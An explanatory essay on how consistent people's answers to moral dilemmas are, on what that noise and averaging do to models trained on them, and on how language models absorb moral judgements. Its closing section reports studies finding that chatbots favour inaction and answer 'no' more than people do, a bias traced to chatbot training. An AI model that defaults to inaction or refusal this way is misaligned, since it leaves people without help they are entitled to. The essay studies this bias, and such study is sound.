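People's answers to sacrificial dilemmas don't seem unusually unstable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collected test-retest correlations for other measures of moral judgement, which ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren compared dilemmas with two questionnaires about morality and found that all three were similarly stable. Asking people about general principles instead of dilemmas may therefore not produce steadier answers.

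Luttrell and Togans (2021) found in five longitudinal studies covering 19 topics that the more people based their attitude to a topic on morality, the more stable that attitude was. This held even after they controlled for how certain people were and how important they considered the topic. But dilemma surveys collect verdicts on particular cases that respondents have probably never considered before.

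### Choosing between kidney patients

Engineers mostly train systems on choices between two options, so repeated choices about which of two patients should get a kidney are closer to real training data than ratings of a single act. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another. They analysed only those who gave at least half of the 600 answers requested, which left 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six of those pairs appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study. The researchers randomly swapped the patients between left and right and reordered their features.

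In one of these pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life and patient B would gain 20. But A had an elderly dependant, while B had none, and had waited five years for a kidney, compared with three for B. A was underweight and B was obese, and B would be able to work longer hours. Answers split 53 to 47 in favour of A. The researchers had designed other pairs so that nearly everyone would agree.

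| Repeated pairs | Answers favouring the more popular patient | Average response stability |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2, three uncontroversial pairs | 99.2–99.7% | 99.0–99.6% |
| Study 1, three uncontroversial pairs | 99.0–99.5% | 98.9–99.5% |
| Study 1, two pairs intended to be controversial | 92.0% and 92.1% | 95.3% and 93.9% |
| Study 2, controversial pair | 71.9% | 87.9% |
| Study 2, controversial pair | 63.2% | 85.8% |
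| Study 1, controversial pair | 59.0% | 89.7% |
| Study 2, controversial pair | 52.9% | 86.4% |

The scores at the top of the table are near-perfect partly because the answers were so lopsided. If 99.5% of all answers favour one patient, people can't have departed from their usual choice in more than 0.5% of answers. With an evenly split pair, each person could still have given the same answer every time, so the figures of 86–88% are more informative. Given how much participants varied, those figures imply that two answers from the same person to the same controversial pair would conflict about a fifth of the time.

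Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study were fully consistent in their answers on all six pairs. On the controversial pairs, individual consistency ranged from 50% to 100%. Accidental clicks probably don't explain the changes, because participants were asked to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

Both groups were small. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study of 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Each pair compared two patients on eight features. In the two easiest repeated pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In two harder pairs, two features favoured each patient and four were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient. On average, people departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time, depending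 on the pair, and least often on the easiest pairs.

People may change their answers more often in real surveys than they did in this study. Keswani and colleagues started with 1,410 participants and kept only those who passed the attention checks and returned at least twice. These participants were probably more patient than a typical visitor to a website like the Moral Machine.

### Why people change their answers

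Most of the evidence suggests that haste doesn't explain why people change their answers. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, average stability was 92.1% for answers that took at least nine seconds, compared with 93.1% for all answers. On the controversial pairs, people took 11 to 14 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9 to 10 seconds when they stuck to it. Keswani and colleagues also found that slower responses were associated with slightly lower stability. Haste may still matter for some people, since the participants who were unstable on every measure answered faster than those who were unstable only on the repeated pairs.

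Conflict between the patients' features seems to affect stability more than the number of features that differ. There was little support for the idea that people lose track when patients differ in too many ways. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, one uncontroversial pair and the three controversial pairs differed on all five features, but stability was 99.0% for the uncontroversial pair and 86–88% for the controversial ones. Keswani and colleagues' design separates the two explanations more sharply. Their easiest pairs differed on all eight features, yet people answered them more consistently than pairs that differed on only four.

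The best-supported explanation for changed answers is that the person favors the two options almost equally. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's answers and used the resulting weights to estimate how strongly that participant preferred one patient over the other. On controversial pairs, participants with a stronger estimated preference gave more stable answers, with a correlation of 0.43. This test was partly circular because the answers used to fit the model included the repeated pairs, so wavering on a pair would pull the estimated preference towards zero. Keswani and colleagues avoided this problem by learning the weights only from pairs that appeared once, and they still found that people's answers were less stable when their estimated preference was weak.

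Keswani and colleagues also tested whether people with complicated rules are less stable. They measured complexity by entropy:

*H* = −Σ *w*ₖ ln *w*ₖ

where *w*ₖ is the share of a person's decision-making that depends on feature *k*. Someone who considers only life expectancy has an entropy of 0, while someone who gives eight features equal importance has an entropy of about 2.08. People with higher entropy were less stable. A person juggling eight considerations might well emphasise different ones on different days. But a participant who clicked at random would also seem to use many features, because the model would find accidental weights for all of them, so high entropy could be a symptom of instability as well as a cause.

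None of this evidence shows what causes people to change their answers, because neither team randomly assigned people to conditions such as answering slowly or following a simple rule.

### Model instability

The repeated pairs made up only a tenth of the questions in each session, or a fifth when they appeared twice. The other answers can help show whether a person's whole way of deciding has changed. Researchers fit one model to a participant's answers from one session and a second model to those from another, then use both to predict the participant's choices on a large set of possible pairs. Model instability is how much the two models' predictions disagree.

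Boerstler and colleagues found that two such models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. Some disagreement is inevitable because 60 answers can't pin down a person's priorities exactly. The researchers therefore simulated respondents who always followed a fixed rule, such as giving the kidney to whoever had waited longest and using other features only to break ties. Two models of the same simulated respondent agreed on about 88% of pairs. The researchers take the difference as evidence that real people change their way of deciding between sessions.

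This comparison is unfair to real people. Suppose a woman's priorities never change, but on close pairs she sometimes picks the patient she slightly disfavours. Her answers will produce a somewhat different model each day, just as they would if her priorities had changed. The simulated respondents never made this kind of mistake. A fairer comparison would have used respondents with fixed weights who occasionally answered at random.

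Models of two different people agreed on 73–75% of pairs. Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that people agreed with themselves only about six percentage points more than with strangers. The real gap is probably wider, because the researchers compared different people using models trained on all of each person's sessions, up to 600 answers, but compared people with themselves using models trained on only 60. Training on more answers reduces noise, which raises the measured agreement between strangers relative to agreement within one person.

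Keswani and colleagues corrected their measure for the agreement that two models would reach by chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, their stability is 0.6. In this study, model stability fell as the time between sessions increased. Random slips should be about as common after one day as after a week, so this decline suggests that some people's priorities changed. But the correlation was only −0.12, so the time between sessions explained very little of the variation in stability.

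Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on each kind of stability. Of the 404 participants, 147 were in the more stable half on both measures and 153 were in the less stable half on both. People with stable responses tended to rely more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. People unstable on both measures kept using many features and changed how much each one counted. The paper reports that these changes grew with every session, but it calculates them as a running total, which can only rise.

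### The close-call reply

A defender of survey data could accept these figures and reply that people change their answers only in close calls, where either answer may be acceptable. If a respondent would be content for either patient to get the kidney, it hardly matters that she picks A on Monday and B on Thursday. Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge that such a respondent could have a stable strategy and break the tie differently each time.

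The kidney studies support much of this reply. People rarely changed their minds when one patient was clearly ahead, so a survey that asked each question once would probably record those verdicts correctly. Changes of mind about sacrificing one person to save five are harder to explain this way. When people switched sides in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, their ratings moved by 3.56 points on average. Someone near the middle of the scale could switch by moving just two points, from 3 to 5. Many participants must have moved further, for instance from 2 to 6, which looks like a change from a fairly firm yes to a fairly firm no. These people don't appear to have seen the case as a tie, although ratings don't measure confidence directly.

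Respondents can also find a choice close for different reasons. One may think that two patients have equal claims and be happy to toss a coin. Another may be torn because she can't decide how to compare one patient's longer wait with the ten more years of life the other would gain. Both could alternate between the patients, and a model would give both respondents a lead near zero. People took longer on their unstable answers, which fits the torn respondent better, although someone looking for a way to break a tie might also slow down.

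Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice matters to the patients even if the respondent is indifferent. For the pair that split 53 to 47, a system that always follows the higher score would give patient A the kidney every time. If the two patients have equal claims, a lottery might be fairer. But a forced-choice survey doesn't record ties, so the designer would have to infer them from repeated answers. Boerstler and colleagues therefore recommend modelling indifference explicitly.

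Designers also cannot leave out the close cases. To learn how many years of life a respondent would trade for a dependant, they need to find the point where her choice switches from one patient to the other, and her answers are least stable around that point. Easy pairs reveal much less about it. If one patient is better on every feature, she will choose that patient however she weighs the features.

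### Noise and changes of mind

Some changes are improvements, as when a respondent decides on reflection that a patient's criminal record should not count. Keswani and colleagues call such changes "legitimate" and say a system should follow them but ignore changes caused by tiredness or inattention.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used their third wave to test whether people had changed their judgements for reasons, since they expected a reasoned change to last. People who had switched sides on a dilemma between the first two waves had about five times the odds of switching between the second and third as people who hadn't. The researchers conclude that the changes generally didn't persist.

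That conclusion seems too strong. Only 12% switched between the second and third waves overall, so odds five times as high would mean that roughly a third of the earlier switchers switched again. This rough calculation ignores the statistical model's adjustments, but it is consistent with most of the changes having lasted at least a week.

Their other evidence is more persuasive. About 16% of participants reported changing their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and these people accounted for only about 19% of the switches. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to switch. The researchers acknowledge that participants may not know why they changed their answers, but there is little sign that reflection caused most of the changes.

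Choices alone can't show why a person's answers changed. Suppose a man chooses between the same two patients six times, picking A three times and then B three times. He seems to have changed his mind, but someone choosing at random would switch exactly once in six answers about 16% of the time. In a study with hundreds of participants and several repeated pairs, some single switches will be accidents. More repetitions would make an accident less likely and could show that the man's preference had really changed, but not why. He might have thought about what a transplant is for, or he might have become bored and started looking only at the patients' ages, and his answers could be the same either way.

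The same ambiguity applies to the participants in Keswani and colleagues' study who came to rely more on a single feature. They might have grown tired and simplified the task, in which case their early answers would be the better guide, or they might have been working out what mattered to them, which would favour the later ones. A designer who always gives more weight to recent answers assumes the second explanation, while one who averages all the sessions treats the change as noise.

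Respondents may not see a repeated question as the same question. Someone who remembers giving the last kidney to the younger patient might feel that it is the older patient's turn, like the participants in Bostyn's shock experiment who switched to share the pain fairly. A measure of response stability would count this as inconsistency, even if the person applied the same principle of fairness throughout.

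Researchers could ask people to explain their choices, as *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) did in interviews about kidney patients, but explanations have limits too. At the end of Keswani and colleagues' study, participants scored how much each feature had influenced them. The people with the most stable responses gave scores that differed most from the weights in their fitted models, probably because they named more features than they used. The difference between groups was only borderline significant, and it did not appear when participants ranked the features or described their strategy in words.

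All three studies lasted about two weeks, which is long enough to detect wavering but probably too short for much moral change. If a hospital repeated its survey after five years and got different answers, it would need to know how many answers would have changed within a week anyway before concluding that people's values had changed.

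## What inconsistent answers do to a trained model

On hard choices between kidney patients, people depart from their usual answer roughly one time in seven. A model trained on their answers won't necessarily go wrong, because Boerstler and colleagues point out that they measured the stability of each participant's judgement, not of everyone's combined judgement. The combined judgement could be steady even if individuals waver, and Noothigattu and colleagues relied on this when they expected averaging to cancel out much of the noise in the Moral Machine data. Whether averaging does this depends largely on whether the errors lean in one direction.

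### Random flips

Suppose everyone has a settled answer to a dilemma, and a share *p* of them favour option A. On the day of the survey, each person has the same probability, *e*, of giving the opposite answer. The answers for A then come from A's supporters who did not flip and B's supporters who did:

observed share for A = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

If 60% favour A and 15% of answers flip at random, A's share of the recorded answers is 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57. Random flips pull the result towards an even split, but A keeps its majority unless more than half of the answers flip. The smaller margin makes the majority harder to detect, so researchers would need about twice as many answers to be equally confident of it.

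So averaging does identify the more popular option, as the reply claims, but it understates the margin. Even with a million answers, A would get only about 57%, because A has more supporters who can err, and so more answers move from A to B than from B to A.

The missing three points affect a system that learns weights. In a Bradley–Terry model, a 60% majority gives A a score 1.5 times B's, but a 57% majority gives A only 1.3 times B's score. The effect is greater on lopsided questions. If 95% of people favour A and 15% of answers flip, the survey records 81.5% for A. The ratio of the scores falls from 19 to 4.4, and A's lead in the weighted totals falls by half.

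A car picks whichever option has the higher total, so flips can change its decisions only if they shrink some weights by a larger proportion than others. Flip rates do differ between questions, from about 6% to 20% in the study by Keswani and colleagues. Suppose 80% of people would spare the young and 80% would spare people crossing legally, but 5% of answers flip on age and 20% flip on lawfulness. The survey would record majorities of 77% and 68%, and the fitted weight for age would be 1.6 times the weight for lawfulness. A car using those weights would spare a child crossing illegally over an elderly person crossing legally, only because people wavered less on questions about age.

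Consistency also affects how much influence each person has. Suppose one respondent picks A nine times out of ten and another picks B seven times out of ten. Their Bradley–Terry leads are 2.2 in favour of A and 0.85 in favour of B, so a model that averages them will choose A. That may be reasonable if the second person wavered because she had only a slight preference, but it is harder to defend if she wavered because she was tired.

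A designer who knows the flip rate can undo the shrinkage by rearranging the formula:

*p* = (observed share − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

In the first example, (0.57 − 0.15) / 0.7 recovers the original 0.6. But to estimate *e*, the designer has to ask the same people the same question more than once, and hardly any Moral Machine users saw the same dilemma twice.

### Flips in one direction

Now suppose A's supporters flip 30% of the time and B's supporters only 5%. A keeps 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and gains 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, so A gets 44% in the survey and loses its majority. One answer in five is wrong. If the same proportion had flipped at random across both groups, A would still have won with 56%.

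Collecting more data only makes the wrong result look more certain to the designer, because the margin of error narrows around the wrong figure. The chance that the sample will happen to show a majority for A is about 11% with 101 respondents and less than one in 10,000 with 1,001.

Inconsistent answers are less likely to overturn large majorities. If 5% of B's supporters switch to A, a 60% majority for A disappears once 20% of A's supporters switch to B, but a 90% majority lasts until 45% of them do.

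Forced choice and framing can both produce one-sided errors of this kind. Asking the same question again would not reveal these errors, because it would bias a person's answers in the same direction each time, making them look consistent.

Randomisation can turn some systematic errors into random ones. A bored respondent who always clicks on the left favours whichever option is there. The Moral Machine and the kidney surveys randomised which side each option appeared on, so over many questions this person's clicks would be split evenly between the options, though they would still dilute everyone else's answers.

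### Asking more than once

If flips are random and independent, a designer can reduce them by asking each person several times and using the majority answer. With three answers, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them flip, which has a probability of

3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³

At a flip rate of 15%, this is about 6%. With five answers, it falls to about 3%. The table shows how the benefit depends on the flip rate:

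| One answer is wrong | Majority of three is wrong | Majority of five is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6% | 3% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% |
| 45% | 43% | 41% |

People change their answers most often on close calls, so repetition helps least on the questions with the most error. For repetition to help, the changes also have to be independent. If a respondent remembers her first answer and repeats it, three answers contain no more information than one. A passing mood can have the same effect on answers given in a single sitting, which is a reason to spread the questions over several days.

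In the example with a 60% majority and a 15% flip rate, a designer who only wants to know which option most people favour would learn more from 3,000 people who answer once than from 1,000 who answer three times. Asking each person more than once is more useful for modelling individuals or estimating the flip rate.

Taking the majority of a person's answers to a repeated question assumes that they have a settled answer. Someone who answers as if tossing a coin will still produce a majority after five repetitions, and more than a third of the time the split will be at least four to one, which a designer could easily mistake for a firm preference. Many more repetitions would expose the coin-tosser, but not someone who constructs an answer from whatever the question makes prominent, as Landy and colleagues think people sometimes do. That person may give the same answer each time the question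 is worded the same way and a different one when the wording changes.

The majority answer can also misrepresent someone who has changed her mind for a good reason, because she may have since rejected it.

### Predicting unstable people

Keswani and colleagues measured how well models predicted participants' choices between kidney patients. They trained two neural networks for each participant on 80% of that person's answers and tested them on the rest. One of the networks used Bradley–Terry scores. They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's pooled answers and tested it on the other half.

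They report that prediction error was 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the participants who were least stable, both in their repeated answers and in the models fitted to their different sessions, than for those who were most stable on both measures. The gap was 16 points for the Bradley–Terry network, similar for the other network, and 5 points for GPT-2. A separate analysis of Bradley–Terry networks trained only on the first session estimated initial error rates of about 14% for the most stable participants and 24% for the least stable.

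Some of this gap would exist even if the models had learned everyone's priorities perfectly, because the test answers contain flips too. If a person flips at rate *e* and a model is wrong about a share *m* of their settled answers, its measured error rate will be *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*m*. For someone who flips 15% of the time, a perfect model will have a measured error rate of 15%, and a model that is wrong about 10% of the settled answers will have one of 22%. A high error rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the wrong priorities. A fairer test would compare the model's predictions with each person's most frequent answers to repeated questions.

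The researchers trained a model on one session and tracked its errors through the later ones. For the least stable participants, the error rate rose over time, which random flips in their answers at a constant rate would not cause. The rise was significant for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and narrowly missed significance for the second. It was small, at a few percentage points over the rest of the study.

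This is some evidence that people's priorities changed, although growing boredom could produce the same trend by making later answers noisier. The result also follows partly from how the researchers grouped participants. They classed these participants as unstable partly because models of their separate sessions differed, so a model of one session was bound to predict the others badly.

GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in every group. Surprisingly, its error rate was 3 points higher for the most stable participants than for those unstable on only one of the two measures. Keswani and colleagues think this is because GPT-2 learned from everyone's pooled answers. Someone with firm but unusual priorities may be hard to predict from other people's answers, even if her own past answers predict her well.

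### Choosing the most informative questions

Answers take time and money to collect, so designers want questions that reveal a lot. In active learning, an algorithm chooses each question based on the answers so far. An algorithm estimating how many years of life a respondent would trade for a dependant might start with a question about ten years, then choose one about five or fifteen depending on the answer. Johnston and colleagues used active learning to study people's preferences about allocating scarce healthcare resources.

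*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) identifies three assumptions behind active learning, in which an algorithm chooses each question based on earlier answers. People's preferences must be stable and unaffected by question order, the model must be able to represent how they decide, and their answers must not be too noisy. Moral preferences may violate all three. An early answer that the respondent would later reject can lead the algorithm to search the wrong range of possible preferences.

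The researchers tested this with simulated respondents who answered up to 50 questions each. They compared random questions with two kinds of active learning. One chose the pair of options that the current model scored closest to a tie. The other, a Bayesian method, chose the pair whose answer would be most informative given what was still uncertain about the respondent's preferences.

In some simulations, the respondents' priorities changed partway through. The Bayesian method generally recovered well when the options had only five features, especially if the change came early. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than asking random questions, and sometimes did worse.

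The effect of noise depended on its source. When respondents' weights stayed fixed and they made mistakes, mostly when the choice was close, the Bayesian method still learned faster than random questioning. When their weights varied from one question to the next, neither active method had an advantage over random questioning at most noise levels. The advantage also shrank or disappeared when respondents followed if-then rules or used features missing from the model.

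One worry about active learning is that it seeks out the close calls on which people most often change their answers. These results partly answer that worry, because errors on close calls were not enough to spoil the Bayesian method. Unstable weights were a bigger problem, and the kidney studies give some reason to think real people have them. But the simulated respondents may have followed much simpler rules than people do, so the size of the effect in a real survey is unknown.

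The researchers suggest that designers could ignore the first few answers or give more weight to recent ones, if they know what kind of instability to expect. The researchers also cite evidence that data collected by active learning is tied to the model that chose the questions. A designer who later decides the model was wrong may have to run a new survey.

### Disagreement between countries

People can disagree with each other even when each of them answers consistently. Awad and colleagues found three major clusters of countries in the Moral Machine data, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. According to Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*, the Western cluster included the United States, much of Europe, Kenya and South Africa, while the Eastern cluster included China, Japan and South Korea. The security company Sophos (2018) lists Latin American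 countries and some places with French influence in the Southern cluster.

The differences between clusters correlated with countries' institutions and cultural traits. MIT News reports that respondents in the Southern cluster were more likely than those in the Eastern cluster to spare the young. But among the 491,921 people who gave demographic details, the researchers found no marked differences by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion.

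*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) gives four countries' scores from the Moral Machine's website. Across 117 countries, the scores for each preference range from 0 where it is weakest to 1 where it is strongest.

| Preference for sparing | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| The young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
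| People of higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's score of 0.00 means that its respondents had the weakest preference for saving more people of the countries compared. Most of them may still have wanted to save the larger group, because the scale shows a country's position relative to the others and can make small differences look large.

When one person flips, combining her answers can recover what she meant. But if a Mexican respondent would spare a child and a Chinese respondent would not, they may have no shared answer for an average to recover. If moral questions have right answers, at least one of them is mistaken, but averaging would reveal the truth only if people were more likely to be right than wrong and made their mistakes independently. People who grow up in the same culture share many influences, so any mistakes they make are likely to be similar.

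A survey that asks each question once cannot show whether people disagree with each other or waver in their own answers. A 60–40 split could mean that 60% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, or that everyone chooses A 60% of the time. If each person were asked twice, everyone would repeat their answer in the first case, but only 52% would in the second.

If one model pools answers from all countries, its results also depend on how many people from each country happened to visit the website. Fitting a separate model to each country avoids this, and *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) notes that grouping respondents by country made predictions of Moral Machine answers more accurate. But people within a country disagree too, so a national model still has to combine conflicting views.

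### How averaging treats minorities

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analyse what happens when a system averages people's weights, as the system built by Noothigattu and colleagues does. They imagine a population with a majority and a minority, and assume for simplicity that everyone in a group has the same weights.

Each group's weights can be pictured as an arrow. The wider the angle between the two arrows, the more cases the groups disagree about. At 90 degrees, they disagree about half of all cases. Averaging produces a third arrow somewhere between them, and the minority's share of victories is

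share of disputed cases the minority wins = (angle between average and majority) / (angle between minority and majority)

If 30% of people belong to the minority, a proportional system would give it 30% of the disputed cases. Averaging gives it less, and its share falls as the disagreement deepens:

| Share of all cases in dispute | Disputed cases won by a 30% minority |
|---|---|
| 17% | 30% |
| 50% | 26% |
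| 83% | 13% |

A minority of 10% that disputed 83% of cases would win only about 2% of them, because opposing weights cancel out. Suppose 70% of people give a feature a weight of +1 and 30% give it −1. The minority lowers the average to +0.4, but the average is still positive, so the majority gets its way whenever that feature decides the case.

Random flips could make this worse. Feffer and colleagues assume that every respondent's weights have the same overall size, but in a fitted Bradley–Terry model, inconsistent answers produce smaller weights. The minority's share in the middle row would fall from 26% to about 13% if flips halved its weights. A group whose members found the survey hard to follow, perhaps because it was in their second language, could lose influence for that reason alone.

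Whether these results are unfair depends on the standard of comparison. Feffer and colleagues compare averaging with proportional influence, but averaging gives the minority more influence than a separate vote on each case, in which a united majority would win every dispute. This advantage disappears if people misreport their preferences to influence the result, because the majority can exaggerate its position just enough to cancel the minority's influence. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever there is a stable outcome, in which neither group could gain by changing its report, the majority wins every disputed case. Moral Machine users had little reason to misreport because no car was going to follow their answers, but people consulted about a real system might have more reason to do so.

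Training one model on everybody's answers may also favour the majority. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* tested this on Moral Machine data, using runs of 100 decisions with high disagreement. In what the paper calls a small experiment, the pooled model performed much like a rule that always picks the option with the most votes. The paper also studies rules that aim to give each group its proportional share of a series of decisions. Such a rule might suit a town dividing its budget, but with driverless cars it could mean that two identical crashes ended differently because it was a different group's turn to decide.

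Feffer and colleagues consider two other methods. The first takes the median of everyone's weights for each feature. This prevents any individual from gaining by exaggerating, but in their two-group model the majority wins every dispute. The second applies one randomly chosen person's weights to everybody. A 30% minority would prevail in 30% of disputes on average, and nobody would have a reason to lie. Economists have objected that this leaves too much to chance, especially for major decisions.

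Picking one person's weights also keeps all of that person's random errors, which averaging was meant to reduce. Averaging across people does reduce those errors, but it also reduces the minority's influence. A designer who wants to preserve the disagreement would first have to reduce the errors by asking each person many more questions than the 14 or so that a typical Moral Machine user answered.

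## What language models take over from human moral judgements

The systems built on the Moral Machine and the kidney surveys learn only from answers to dilemmas. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn human moral judgements from many sources, and only a tiny part of those judgements comes from dilemma surveys. Their answers to dilemmas are therefore only indirect evidence about whether dilemma judgements make good training data, but they do bear on one premise of the argument, that a model trained on inconsistent judgements learns the inconsistency too. In experiments, models have also been inconsistent where people mostly were not, which suggests that people's judgements are not the only source of the problem.

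### How human judgements reach a language model

Models pick up most of these judgements from ordinary writing. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* puts the size of this collection at two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for Meta's Llama 2 and over 15 trillion for Llama 3. In this text, people condemn, excuse and argue about each other's behaviour, usually without being asked to by a survey. The text probably also includes discussions of the trolley problem. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that models tend to reproduce the most common patterns of word use. A judgement that thousands of people repeat is therefore likely to influence a model more than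 a careful one that appears once.

Developers can also train a model on labelled moral examples, as Delphi's did. Each example pairs a description of a situation with somebody's verdict.

To turn a pretrained model into a chatbot, developers usually train it further on sample answers and on people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same request. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their rankings, often using the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Some developers replace many of the human ratings with ratings from an AI system that follows a written list of principles.

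Raters and survey respondents answer different questions. A rater may think a car should swerve and still give a higher rating to a chatbot's answer that politely declines to choose. A model trained on such ratings can therefore learn a moral position that few of the raters hold.

### The dispute over Delphi

Delphi drew the most direct criticism of training on labelled examples because it learned its verdicts from them. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argued that any such system is "unsafe at any accuracy".

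Some of their objections concern the data. The Commonsense Norm Bank combines five older datasets, all of which took at least some of their situations from Reddit. Three rely entirely or substantially on a single forum, where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk supplied the judgements, and where the datasets report demographics, these workers were overwhelmingly white and American. Some of the judgements are not moral ones. For example, Delphi's judgement that it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy is health advice.

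Talat and colleagues' other objections would apply to any dataset. A model that fitted the Norm Bank perfectly would match the results of a poll of the same population taken at the time. They think that ethics develops through debate and dissent, which an average of existing opinions cannot replace. They also reject the developers' description of Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, one that only describes what people believe. They argue that answering "it's wrong" when a user types in an action is prescriptive.

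Developers could answer many of the objections to the data by recruiting more widely and removing labels that are not about morality. The objection to averaging is deeper, but it would apply even if everyone's answers were stable.

Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, tested how small changes affect a classifier similar to Delphi, trained on Moral Stories, one of the datasets in the Norm Bank. The classifier labelled actions as moral or immoral with 99.8% accuracy when the input included the relevant social norm and the action's consequences, and with 84% accuracy when the input described only the action.

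Fitzgerald edited the first 333 stories to make contrast sets, which are test cases that differ slightly from ones a model handles well. When he changed three to five words to reverse the correct label, accuracy fell to as low as 51%, no better than guessing. A classifier that ignored the edits would have scored close to zero, since its old answers would now be wrong, so this one changed its answer about half the time.

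Another of Fitzgerald's edits more closely resembles a framing effect. He described the same events in loaded language, for example by changing "throwing away children's clothes" to "throwing away clothes that could have gone to impoverished children". The correct labels stayed the same, but accuracy fell to 77%. However, he wrote the edits himself and did not compare the classifier with people, who might also have changed their verdicts. He concedes that the second description may also imply that the person had an easy chance to donate the clothes.

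In their 2025 journal article, Delphi's developers conceded some of the criticism. They describe Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgements of participants in the United States, and acknowledge that it has limited cultural awareness and is prone to bias. They propose combining the crowd's judgements with principles that can correct them, as Rawls suggested. The description of Delphi as a predictor answers the complaint about whose morality it represents, at least for readers of the article. It does less to answer the complaint that Delphi is prescriptive, because a user who reads "it's wrong" is not told that this is a prediction about Americans.

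### Biases that people did not share

Chatbots have largely replaced specialised systems like Delphi as a source of moral advice. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares four models with people, and *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiments. In the first experiment, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 answered the same 22 questions as a representative sample of 285 Americans. Thirteen questions were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

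In the moral dilemmas, both people and the models showed omission bias, a tendency to favor doing nothing. The models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. They seem to have favoured both altruism and inaction, and the two tendencies roughly cancelled out when they conflicted. A researcher who had asked only the questions in which helping required action would have concluded that the models answered much like people.

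The models also tended to answer "no". Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. The question can be whether you leave the call to help, or whether you stay on it rather than help. Someone who always prefers inaction would answer "no" to the first version and "yes" to the second, while answering "no" to both is a contradiction.

Cheung and colleagues tested for this in a second experiment with 474 people and in a third with everyday situations adapted from the same Reddit forum that supplied much of Delphi's data. According to 404 Media, people's answers to the everyday questions differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the "yes" and "no" forms. The gap for the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

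The models' inconsistency was at least twice as large as the one in the human sample. This error is systematic, so asking a model the same question many times would not remove it. However, the participants had not written the models' training text or rated their answers, so the comparison does not rule out a similar bias among the people who had.

### Where the bias towards "no" comes from

In their last experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one that had only been pretrained, one that Meta had trained as a chatbot, and Centaur, which researchers had trained further on people's responses in psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot had strong biases towards inaction and answering "no", while the other two did not. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably arise when developers train models to be chatbots.

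This is evidence against the simplest worry about human data, since Centaur learned directly from people's recorded choices and did not acquire the biases. But the experiment covers one family of models, and a pretrained model can appear unbiased because its answers have little to do with the question. Chatbot training also introduces new human judgements, not just a new method. Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour. If so, people's judgements may still be responsible, but through their ratings of answers rather than their verdicts on dilemmas. According to the published paper, the intuitions of ordinary people and developers can be "a bad guide to moral AI".

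Training on ratings can also turn a slight human preference into a strong one. Suppose raters compare two equally well-written answers, one recommending inaction and one recommending action, and favour inaction 55% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, inaction then has a lead of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If reinforcement learning works perfectly, it changes the odds that the chatbot recommends inaction as follows:

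new odds = old odds × *e*^(lead / β)

β sets how heavily the training penalises the chatbot for departing from its earlier behaviour. If the odds of recommending inaction were even before this training and β is 0.1, they become about 7.4 to 1, so the chatbot recommends inaction 88% of the time. The training method makes a preference that came from people much larger.

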